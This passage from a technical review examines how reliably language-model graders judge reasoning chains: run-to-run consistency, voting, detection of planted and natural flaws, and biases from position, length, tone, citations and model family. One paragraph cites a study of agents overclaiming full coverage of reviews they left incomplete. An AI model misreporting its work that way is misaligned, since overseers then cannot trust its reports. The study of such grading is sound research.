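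Reasoning seems harder to grade consistently. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) had a grader classify 200 chains of reasoning twice, asking whether they contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed. The grader found no false premises in 45 chains on the first run, but found some in 12 of those on the second. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro grade 48 proofs from 0 to 7 in 16 runs each, at a temperature of 0.1. The runs agreed on 38 proofs (79%). Eight possible grades and 16 runs allow more disagreement than a yes-or-no label and three runs, so part of the gap between these studies comes from their design.

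Even with the same grader and items, a repeatability figure depends on the number of runs and the rule for counting agreement, so it means little without both. For example, if any two runs agree on 95% of items, and every item is equally unstable, eight runs will all agree on only 81%.

Small changes in labels can also add up to large changes in the final grade. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two graders assess 52 AI-written research papers four times. The table gives the share of labels that were the same in all four runs.

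| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric items on the research task | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Rubric items on integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Overall grade of the paper | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single items but much less consistent on the overall grade. A paper meets a condition only if it passes every item under that condition, so one changed verdict on a decisive item can change the grade. GPT-6 Astra's changes fell more often on papers that had already failed for other reasons. The same can happen with decompositions that pass only if every step passes.

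Verdicts that change between runs tend to be on borderline items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one grader gave a probability that an answer met each criterion. Over five runs on chemistry answers, every changed verdict was on an item whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a grader classify 774 reports by agents that had left a review incomplete. Eight runs were unanimous on 91.1% of the reports. Of the other 69, 43 were split over whether the agent had claimed full coverage or just failed to mention the gap. A clearer rule for distinguishing those two cases might help more than further runs.

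These flips had little effect on the study's overall rates, which moved by less than one percentage point when the researchers drew one of the eight verdicts at random for each report. Item-level noise is therefore a bigger problem when filtering individual decompositions than when comparing averages. Stable averages can still be wrong, because misses and false alarms may not cancel out.

### Repeatable and wrong

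Suppose a grader chooses between two labels, is right with probability *a* on every item, and has independent runs. Two runs agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

This is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for *a* = 0.9 and 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 for *a* = 0.1, so the repeatability figure can't distinguish a good grader from one that is nearly always wrong. A deterministic grader that never flags missing hours still gives the same verdict every time.

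In *Continual Learning Exam*, the grader disagreed with the human labels on 3.1% of a sample of 732 items, about six times the 0.5% on which it changed its own label. Most of its disagreements with people would therefore probably recur on another run. Norman and colleagues found that graders can repeat their own verdicts almost perfectly and still strongly favour an answer because of its position.

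A grader can also become more accurate without becoming more consistent. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests graders on instructions with several constraints, letting the graders reason improved their F1 scores but didn't always make their verdicts more consistent.

High repeatability, like a high agreement rate, may only mean that one label is common. A grader that passed each decomposition with 95% probability, without reading it, would give the same verdict twice 90.5% of the time.

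### Changing the prompt or the model

*JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 graders on 880 items and measured how well each grader agreed with itself when the prompt was reworded and when the same prompt was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by 0.057 on the next most affected task. A coverage score from 0 to 4 may therefore need more testing with different wordings than a pass-or-flag label does.

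Changing the model usually has a larger effect than repeating a run. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, three graders based on different models agreed with one another on 92.9% to 96.6% of rubric items. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) presents FactForm, a grader of short factual answers in which a model fills in a fixed form and a program turns the entries into a score from 0 to 1. FactForm's scores differed by 0.0136 on average between two runs with the same model, slightly less than those of three more conventional graders (0.0159 to 0.0206). Between two different models, FactForm's average difference rose to 0.033, compared with 0.021 and 0.020 for two of the conventional graders.

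That average includes a few complete reversals. About 93% of FactForm's cross-model difference came from 4.4% of the 842 answers. The two models must have differed by roughly 0.7 points on these 37 or so answers, and their scores on the rest were nearly identical. The conventional graders' figures also omit one kind of inconsistency, because they exclude the 8% to 13% of answers that the second model declined to score under their prompts. FactForm was nevertheless the most accurate grader with its main model, so cross-model consistency is not a measure of accuracy either.

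Even two versions of one model can differ systematically. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Gemini 2.5 graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 did on a scale of 0 to 7, using the same rubrics. If researchers switched versions between two sets of proofs, the second set could appear better or worse for that reason alone.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared three models and native speakers of 11 languages on 179 reasoning traces. The raters agreed on whether the answer was right but not on what was wrong with the reasoning. Each language had only one human reviewer, so the study can't show how much of this disagreement would also arise between two people. A comparison between graders of decompositions should at least check whether they flag the same step.

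### Verdicts that contradict each other

Some contradictions are easy to detect without human labels, such as when a grader reports no wrong step but also calls one of the steps invalid. Detecting others requires reading the argument. Ospanov and colleagues describe a proof that human graders gave 0 out of 7 because it defined a graph wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro deducted points for the definition but gave full credit for two later parts that depended on it, and its average grade was 5.25.

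A grader's pairwise choices can also conflict with its scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that graders often pick a winner between two answers even when they give both almost the same average score. This is partly because they have to choose, and allowing ties would make the choices and scores easier to reconcile.

A program can prevent some contradictions by deriving the final label from the grader's answers to narrower questions, as FactForm does. But a wrong answer to one of those questions still produces a wrong label.

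### What voting repairs

If three independent runs are each right with probability *a*, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*)

For *a* = 0.9 this is 0.729 + 0.243, or about 97%. The table compares this grader with others whose errors are partly or wholly the same in every run.

| Grader | One run is right | Two runs agree | Majority of three is right |
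|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.9 on every item | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Right with probability 0.95 on 95 of 100 items, always wrong on five | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Always right on 90 of 100 items, always wrong on ten | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Right with probability 0.1 on every item | 10% | 82% | 3% |

Of the three graders with 90% accuracy, the most repeatable one gains nothing from voting because it makes the same errors in every run. Voting makes the inaccurate grader in the last row less accurate.

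Ospanov and colleagues found both kinds of error. Voting over 16 runs slightly improved agreement with experts on average across the models they tested, but it made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores were 1.35 points too high in a single run and 1.38 too high after voting. On one proof that deserved a 5, all 16 runs gave a 7, and one run's output identified the algebraic error but called it a typo.

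Averaging scores has the same limit. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, the correlation between one grader's scores and human grades on 90 proofs was 0.563 for a single run and 0.726 for the average of five. If the runs differ only by independent random error, these figures imply that averaging more runs could not raise the correlation above about 0.80. Adding a different grader raised it past 0.8.

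A higher reliability figure after averaging doesn't show that errors shared across runs have gone. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had a model grade 20 solutions five times and reports an intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency between runs, of 0.748 for one run and 0.937 for the average of five. The standard formula for averaging, 5*r* / (1 + 4*r*), turns 0.748 into 0.937, so the second figure follows from the first and adds no evidence about accuracy.

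Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In an example from *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (2025), three models look for the first wrong step, and two of them initially misplace it. A majority vote at that point could have overruled the model that was right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures the correlation between graders' errors separately from their accuracy.

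### A protocol for testing consistency

Researchers can run the grader five times on every item in the calibration set. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for leaderboards, and that number is reasonable here too. If the grader is equally likely to give an item either of two labels, both labels will appear 94% of the time in five runs but only 50% of the time in two. If it gives the less common label one time in ten, five runs will still miss the instability 59% of the time.

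The set needs enough flawed and borderline items, because verdicts on easy ones rarely change. Each run should start in a fresh session with the settings planned for the full run. Caching must be off, or the service may return a stored reply. Spreading the runs over several days exposes the grader to different server loads, and logging the model version shows whether the provider changed it. Researchers can then test two rewordings of the prompt and one other model on the same items, and compare each result with how consistently the grader repeats its verdicts. They can also use a script to count contradictory labels.

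The report should show whether unstable items are also the ones on which the grader disagrees with people. Here is an invented result for 80 sound and 20 flawed decompositions:

| Human label | Grader right in all five runs | Verdict changed | Grader wrong in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (80) | 68 | 7 | 5 |
| Flawed (20) | 12 | 4 | 4 |

The grader gave the same verdict in all five runs for 91% of the sound items but only 80% of the flawed ones, or 89% overall. If its sensitivity averaged 0.90 and its specificity 0.70 over those runs, voting would at best raise them to 0.94 and 0.80, by settling every changed verdict correctly. The nine items the grader got wrong every time would still need a better rubric, a different grader or a second look at the human label.

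## Do graders notice wrong steps and missing steps?

Graders catch most wrong steps, but they also flag many sound ones and often misidentify which step is wrong. They are worse at detecting missing steps, including when the grader is a model released in 2026. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers take reasoning that people have approved, introduce a known flaw, and check whether the grade falls.

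### What planted flaws can test

A researcher could plant a flaw in the walking example by changing the weekly total from 350 km to 450 km or by deleting the hours walked per day. The researcher would then know exactly where the flaw is. Researchers can make as many flawed decompositions as they want this way, even if flaws are rare in ordinary samples.

The damaged and original versions differ in only one place, so a consistent difference in their grades must come from the edit. But a grader might lower its score after any edit, even a harmless one. *AgentSynth* (2025), which uses a grader to check the work of computer-use agents, therefore includes both near-misses, such as a file saved under an almost correct name, and harmless edits, such as a resized window. A good grader should fail the near-misses and pass the harmless edits.

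*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) separates deletions that leave a gap in the derivation from those that remove only something redundant, such as a restatement. For example, if a solution gives the distance per day twice, deleting one mention leaves no gap. A random deletion may be of either kind, so a grader that gives the same score after one isn't necessarily wrong.

The main weakness of planted flaws is that they may not resemble natural errors. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared bugs written by a model with bugs by real students. Annotators mistook 84% of the model's submissions for students' work, but as a group the model's bugs were too uniform. Faulty conditions and wrong boundaries made up 68% of them, while 28% of the students' submissions had logical errors that fitted none of the named categories. Planted reasoning errors could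 be just as narrow, and a grader tested only on them might look better than it is.

Natural errors also carry into later steps. Someone who miscalculates the weekly total as 450 km then compares 450 with 600. If a researcher changes only the total, the next step still uses 350, and the contradiction gives the grader an extra clue.

### Google DeepMind's scores above 95%

Google DeepMind's 2025 grader of legibility and coverage relied on planted flaws for its validation. Emmons and colleagues define the coverage scale as follows:

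| Score | How much of the necessary reasoning is present |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Just a few concepts and steps |
| 2 | Some, but several important steps are missing |
| 3 | Most, but not all |
| 4 | All |

One of their examples asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. Reasoning that contains only √25 = 5 gets a 2, because it doesn't show where the 25 comes from. Reasoning that shows the full arithmetic but doesn't state the Pythagorean theorem gets a 3. A complete derivation followed by a wrong second attempt still gets a 4 if the final answer is right, so this scale is not meant to detect wrong steps.

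The researchers made the chemistry cases by hand, starting from a model's solution that a person had judged perfect. They removed larger and larger parts of it until only a statement of intent remained. They also used these cases to improve the prompt.

The test on other damaged solutions used expert-level questions from two test sets, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers removed random paragraphs, had a model find and remove an important step, or deleted the whole text. The remaining text often still scored high for legibility while its coverage score fell. Nobody had decided what score each damaged solution deserved, so this check could show only that the scores moved in the right direction and by a plausible amount.

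The researchers then graded correct solutions from five models on hard tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, average coverage ranged from 95.3% to 99.4% of the maximum, and average legibility from 97.3% to 99.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, Qwen3 235B, scored 94.0% for coverage and 93.6% for legibility.

These checks were not a broad comparison with human annotation, and Emmons and colleagues themselves call the tests sanity checks and the prompt preliminary.

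### One altered step in a sound chain

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested graders on wrong steps and missing steps separately. They started from PRM800K, a dataset by Lightman and colleagues (2023) with 800,000 human labels on steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Each label marks a step as correct and useful, neutral, or incorrect. Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions in which every step was labeled correct and useful, with a median length of 13 steps.

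In the wrong-step test, a model rewrote one step in each chain so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. The model might change "add 19*x*" to "subtract 19*x*", swap two quantities or apply the wrong rule. The altered step was always between 30% and 90% of the way through the chain, and the other steps stayed the same.

The graders did two tasks. In the first, they received the altered step and everything before it, and judged whether the step followed. In the second, they received the whole chain and had to identify the first step that did not follow, if any. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original chains to measure false alarms.

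| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single step* | | | |
| Altered steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Original steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Youden's J | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| *Whole chain* | | | |
| Altered chains flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Altered step named exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Untouched chains flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
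| Youden's J | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

False alarms change the ranking because a grader can catch more errors by flagging more steps. On single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps but also flagged nearly three in ten original ones, so it had the lowest J. The model o4-mini caught slightly fewer altered steps, though the difference was not statistically significant, and raised about a third as many false alarms. On whole chains, GPT-4.1 caught slightly more errors than DeepSeek-V3.1 but had a lower J.

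All three graders named the right step in fewer altered chains than they flagged, by 26 to 33 percentage points. When they named the wrong step, it tended to be too early. Across all the steps they named, they were 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early on average. Mittal and Arike suggest that graders stop at the first step that looks suspicious.

The false alarms support this explanation. A grader has to name the first bad step, so a false alarm makes its answer wrong only if it comes before the altered step. The altered step was on average about 56% of the way through the chain, so if false alarms were spread evenly, about 56% of them would come before it. GPT-4.1 flagged 54.9% of untouched chains, so it should name too early a step in roughly 31% of altered ones.

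| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step expected from false alarms | 31% | 28% | 23% |
| Wrong step actually named | 32% | 33% | 26% |

This estimate is rough, and some of the graders' wrong answers named a step after the altered one, not before it. But it suggests that a grader with fewer false alarms would also locate errors much better. The size of the mistakes is consistent with this, since between 19% and 24% of the steps that graders named were more than two steps away from the altered one, too far to be near misses.

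The prompts may have caused some of the false alarms. They contain the steps but not the question, so a sound step that takes a number from the question can look unsupported. In the walking example, the 600 km in the last step appears only in the question. The grader also has 13 chances to raise a false alarm in a typical chain, which helps explain why graders flagged more whole chains than single steps.

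Some of the recorded misses may not be grader errors either. One rewrite changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true and is a flaw only if the solution needs 5!. Mittal and Arike defend their labels partly by noting that all three graders caught 79.8% of the altered steps. That supports the labels on those steps, but not on the ones that graders passed. An expert could settle this by reviewing the passed steps, of which there were 36 for o4-mini.

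Detection also varied with the kind of edit. On single steps, o4-mini caught 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but only 81% (30 of 37) of moderate rewrites, which changed more of the wording. The altered steps it missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught, so graders may do worse on decompositions written mostly in words.

### Missing steps

For the coverage test, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle region of each chain, which produced 1,800 damaged chains. In a typical 13-step chain, this removed one, three, four or six steps. The graders used the 0 to 4 scale of Emmons and colleagues. GPT-4.1 also wrote the reference scores, using the complete chain and a list of the deleted steps.

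| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Every grader scored above the reference at every level. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the graders' averages were still close to 3, the score for reasoning with most of its steps. The reference average of 2.17 implies that several important steps were missing, although a score near 3 is reasonable by step count alone, since a typical chain still has seven of its 13 steps.

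GPT-4.1 graded both with and without the list of deleted steps, so its two columns show what difference the list made. When half the middle steps were deleted, its average score was 2.44 with the list and 3.39 without it. Without the list, it may have overlooked gaps that it would otherwise have penalised. Or the list may have made it too strict, for example by leading it to count deleted restatements as losses. Deciding between these explanations requires human reference scores, which the study does not have.

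The scores were even less useful for finding the incomplete chains. At the 10% level, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 95% of chains the top score, and its ranking of the chains had almost no correlation with the reference ranking (−0.01). The highest correlation for any grader at any level was 0.33.

These results make Google DeepMind's high scores harder to interpret. At the 10% level, the three graders' average scores were 94% to 98% of the maximum, even though a typical chain was missing a step. Most solutions could therefore be missing a step even when the average coverage score is above 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be a better grader than these three, but the published checks don't show how it scores a solution with one small gap.

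The study is also limited because all its chains come from one mathematics dataset and each task used a single prompt. Newer models have replaced all three graders, so the rates are out of date, but later studies have found similar weaknesses in more recent models.

### Why capable graders overlook gaps

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in mathematics solutions without changing the final answer, and checked all 1,001 flawed solutions by hand. The table shows their four kinds of flaw in the walking example.

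| Flaw | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reasoning | The solution never gives the hours per day | 228 |
| Shuffled reasoning | The comparison comes before the weekly total | 259 |
| Missing premise | The question doesn't give a distance, but the solution uses 600 km | 258 |
| Circular reasoning | "No, because nobody can walk 600 km in a week" | 256 |

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 on a flawed solution counted as noticing the flaw. Claude Fable 5 did best, noticing the flaw in 83.4% of the flawed solutions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.9%. GPT 5 managed only 51.6%. All nine gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, so the better models were not just grading every solution more strictly.

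The models caught most of the circular solutions, but all of them did poorly on missing reasoning. Their instructions were to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning and to look for logical gaps. But the rubric defines the top grade by whether the question is answered accurately and completely, which may have led some graders not to penalize a gap before a correct answer.

People had the same trouble. Sun and colleagues gave the task to 195 US adults, using only the easier problems. The participants noticed 74.5% of the flaws and accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions. Their J was therefore 0.58, compared with at least 0.74 for Claude Fable 5 on the full set. They were close to chance on missing reasoning. A calibration set labeled by people like these may not reveal that a grader overlooks the same gaps.

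A likely reason is that a capable reader fills in the gap without noticing. In one problem, a collection of 60 vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution asserts that there are 20 trucks and supports this with invented principles. GPT 6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Emmons and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that the grader's own abilities determine which steps it considers necessary.

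*LogicGraph* (2026) contains a simpler case, in which a solution concluded from two facts that something was "controlled" but left out the rule that connects them to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language-model graders accepted it. Formal checkers can't supply a missing rule from general knowledge, so they are useful for finding gaps wherever researchers can reliably translate the reasoning into a formal language.

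A correct final answer makes gaps easier to overlook. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had passed and added 1 to the final answer, changing nothing else. The models then reversed their verdicts on 51% to 87% of these solutions. Testing a grader mainly on solutions with wrong answers will therefore make it look much better at finding flaws than it is.

Even models trained specifically to judge reasoning often miss gaps in it. Sun and colleagues tested four such models, including three process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps. The four models caught 74% to 91% of the circular solutions but only 18% to 49% of the solutions with missing reasoning.

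PRMBench, a benchmark that sorts errors by type, shows a smaller difference in the same direction. Its score averages the F1 for flawed steps and for sound steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the benchmark's error categories, which include missing prerequisites and steps that contradict facts.

| Process reward model | Contradicted facts | Missing prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
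| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 71.7 | 57.7 |
| NS-PRM | 74.1 | 63.5 |

The first row comes from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) and the second from *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), whose model works with a program that checks each step's calculations.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. *MedPRMBench* (2026) uses the same score for medical reasoning, and the best general-purpose grader it tested, GPT-5.4, reached 75.4. Graders did worst on chains with redundant steps (64.5) and misleading ones (67.0).

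### Errors that nobody planted

ProcessBench, the benchmark of 3,400 solutions described earlier, contains errors that models made on their own. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (October 2026) tested two small open models on 200 of its flawed solutions from each of three difficulty levels. The models found the first wrong step in about half of the grade-school solutions (52% and 49%) but only a third of the olympiad-level ones (33% and 32%). The best strategy based on position alone would have succeeded about 20% of the time. The test included no sound solutions, so it did not measure false alarms.

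*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a stronger grader and provides a close comparison with the planted errors. GPT-4o wrote proofs without being told to make mistakes, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first step that broke each flawed proof. GPT-5.4 then graded the proofs. The exact-location figures below are calculated from the paper's counts and overall accuracy.

| Errors | Grader | Flawed items flagged | Error located exactly | Sound items flagged |
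|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, one per chain | o4-mini | 94% | 68% | 40% |
| Natural, 197 olympiad proofs | GPT-5.4 | 96% | 68% | 22% |
| Natural, 70 university proofs | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 60% | 17% |

GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms, but the gap between detecting and locating errors was as large with natural errors as with planted ones, so it is not an artefact of planting. Since there were fewer false alarms to explain the gap, other causes must matter more here, such as real uncertainty about where a proof fails.

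Detection rates are lower on harder material. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and experts analysed each one. A second model then compared each grader's explanation with the experts' analysis, including where the errors were.

| Grader | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with a matching explanation | Youden's J |
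|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.34 |

Claude Opus 4.8 passed more than six in ten flawed proofs. Even GPT-5.5 passed more than a quarter, and about a quarter of its rejections were for reasons that did not match the experts'. The graders would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed. The errors in the previous comparison may also have been easier to spot, because they came from GPT-4o, an old model.

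A grader's detection rate therefore depends heavily on where the errors came from and how researchers chose them. Planting flaws is a good way to test whether a grader overlooks a particular kind of problem, but to estimate the share of flaws it will miss in use, researchers need natural errors from the model whose reasoning it will grade.

Natural errors are also harder to assign to one step. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a solution that miscounts the days left in a month at step 2 and builds on the mistake. The grader placed the error at step 5. This is the opposite of the early bias with planted errors, perhaps because a natural error carries through later steps and may become obvious only when it produces a strange result.

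Kong and colleagues observe that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the first fatal error, so their experts recorded fixable errors separately from the fatal one. A grader that names an early slip is right if the rubric specifies the first error of any kind, but too early if it specifies the first fatal one.

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat steps that rely on an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses unedited solutions by frontier models to recent olympiad problems, counts such steps as wrong. The grading prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), written for Claude Opus 5.5, counts them as right if the reasoning is otherwise valid. In the wrong-step version of the walking example, the comparison of 450 with 600 is an error under the first rule but not under the second. The weekly total is the first error under both rules,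 but a grader that follows one rule and is tested on labels from the other will seem to misjudge every step that depends on that error.

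## What other than quality moves the grade?

Tone, padding, citations, a correct final answer and the identity of the model that wrote a decomposition can all change its grade. A grader is biased if its labels differ systematically from the reference labels, and the differences vary with such a feature rather than with quality. Random variation between runs averages out over many items, but bias does not, so it can make a worse system look better. The best-known bias, a preference for an answer because of its position, has largely disappeared in recent graders, but tone and citations still strongly affect their grades.

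### Two tests for bias

An edit test alters one feature of a decomposition without affecting its quality and checks whether the grade changes. For example, a researcher could pad each step of the walking example with a sentence that adds nothing. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, take the share of verdicts that change after an edit, subtract the share that change on a plain rerun, and call the difference the excess.

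*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts only items that the grader judged correctly before the edit, because consistency alone can't distinguish a biased verdict from one that was already wrong. The edit may also change the quality itself. For example, a padded step may be less clear and deserve a lower grade, so people should label some of the edited versions.

Regression uses the calibration set as it is. Researchers subtract the human score from the grader's score for each item and relate this error to the features they suspect:

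error = *a* + *b* × length + *c* × related

If length is measured relative to the average, and "related" is 1 when the grader and the writer belong to the same model family and 0 otherwise, then *a* measures general leniency, *b* a preference for length and *c* favouritism. The error is a better target than the grader's score because longer decompositions may be better. Suppose people give short decompositions an average of 2.5 for coverage and long ones 3.0, while the grader gives them 2.5 and 3.6. The grader's averages differ by 1.1 points, but the human averages also differ by 0.5, so the bias is 0.6.

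*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fits human and grader scores together in one regression model that accounts for the limits of an ordered scale and shows how uncertain each effect is. Regression has trouble separating the effects of features that occur together, such as length and difficulty, and it can't detect a bias that the annotators share. It is therefore a good way to find features that may affect the grade, which an edit test can then check.

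Lukassen and colleagues ran edit tests on models that pick the better of two answers. The table shows excess changes per 100 verdicts for two older models and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). The bottom row shows broken reasoning that the grader overlooked.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
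| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Break the reasoning of the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 |

The edits to length, tone and reasoning used mathematics and science questions, while the others used general chat questions. A model wrote the rewrites, and the study did not have people check them. The results are a good guide to which features to test on decompositions, but the effects on a grader that scores one decomposition at a time could be larger or smaller.

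### Length and number of steps

Long answers are often thorough, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the 2026 models penalise it. Padding the worse answer barely changed their choices because they were already choosing the better one, so a test that padded only worse answers would have missed the penalty.

Reward models, which score answers during training, have changed in a similar way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had a model lengthen correct mathematics answers from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model preferred the longer versions, while newer ones could score them lower. *CoLD* (2025) found that process reward models, which score individual steps, consistently gave higher scores to wordier steps with the same logic. Researchers should therefore measure which way their own grader is biased.

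The number of steps has its own effect on the grade. If one flagged step fails the whole decomposition, every extra step is another chance of a false alarm, so splitting a sound argument into more steps can lower its grade.

Graders may also be harsher on steps near the end of a chain. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K and compared its labels with the human ones. The grader was too strict overall, and more so towards the end of a chain (a correlation of −0.25 between position and error). It also under-rated steps that perform a calculation by 14.6 percentage points, so a model that writes out its arithmetic could score worse than one that mostly describes its strategy.

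### Order of presentation

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families compare answers in both orders. The graders chose the first answer 78% of the time, and in 55% of pairs they chose a different winner after the swap. Indecision alone can't explain the 55% rate. If a grader picks a given answer with probability *p* regardless of order, and its two verdicts are independent, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%.

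Those models date from 2024, and the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested show little of this bias. The bias persists in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of grader that returns a probability for each option without writing text. Swapping the answers changed 8 to 24 more of their verdicts per 100 than chance would.

The order of the text within a decomposition can affect its grade even when the grader has no second answer to compare. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, inserted four true but irrelevant statements into reasoning before graders judged the final answer. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the start, but only to 39% when they came at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed almost nothing after either edit, so the position made little difference. In the walking example, the speed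 and the hours don't depend on each other, so researchers could swap them to test for this bias.

### Preference for related models

A grader may favour text from its own model family because that text is familiar. This bias is hard to measure because the family's answers may deserve their high scores. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the grader. In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting each tie as half a win.

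| Family | Support from its own grader | Support from the other graders | Difference | Own grader's support for the family minus its support for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |

With the answers fixed, the Qwen and Yi graders favoured their own families equally. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi unbiased in the right-hand column only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The average preference across the four families was 6.7 points, and accounting for human verdicts did not reduce it.

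Familiarity is a plausible cause of the effect. The graders assigned each token of same-family text about twice the probability they assigned to a token from another family. Controlling for this difference removed 61% of the statistical effect, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused it.

Not all graders favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B favoured other models' answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant self-preference in any of three model families after subtracting both human scores and other graders' scores.

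There is less evidence on reasoning. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its own reasoning and answers when it judged them straight after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged them as an outside grader. Two larger Qwen models passed 62.6% and 65.1%. Tu and colleagues therefore found no sign that the model favoured its own work, but this comparison would not reveal a preference for the whole Qwen family.

### Tone, citations and fluent reasoning

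Emotional tone had the largest effect on most of the 2026 models. Part of that effect may be justified, since an emotional rewrite can also make a solution less clear. The 2026 models also came to disfavor answers with citations, which is defensible because the citations were invented. Similar cues in a decomposition might be a step that opens with "clearly" or one that names a theorem without using it.

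Fluent reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing. Tu and colleagues had graders judge answers to factual questions, first without the reasoning and then with it. Only 23% of the answers were right. The rates below are calculated from the published figures.

| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
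| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

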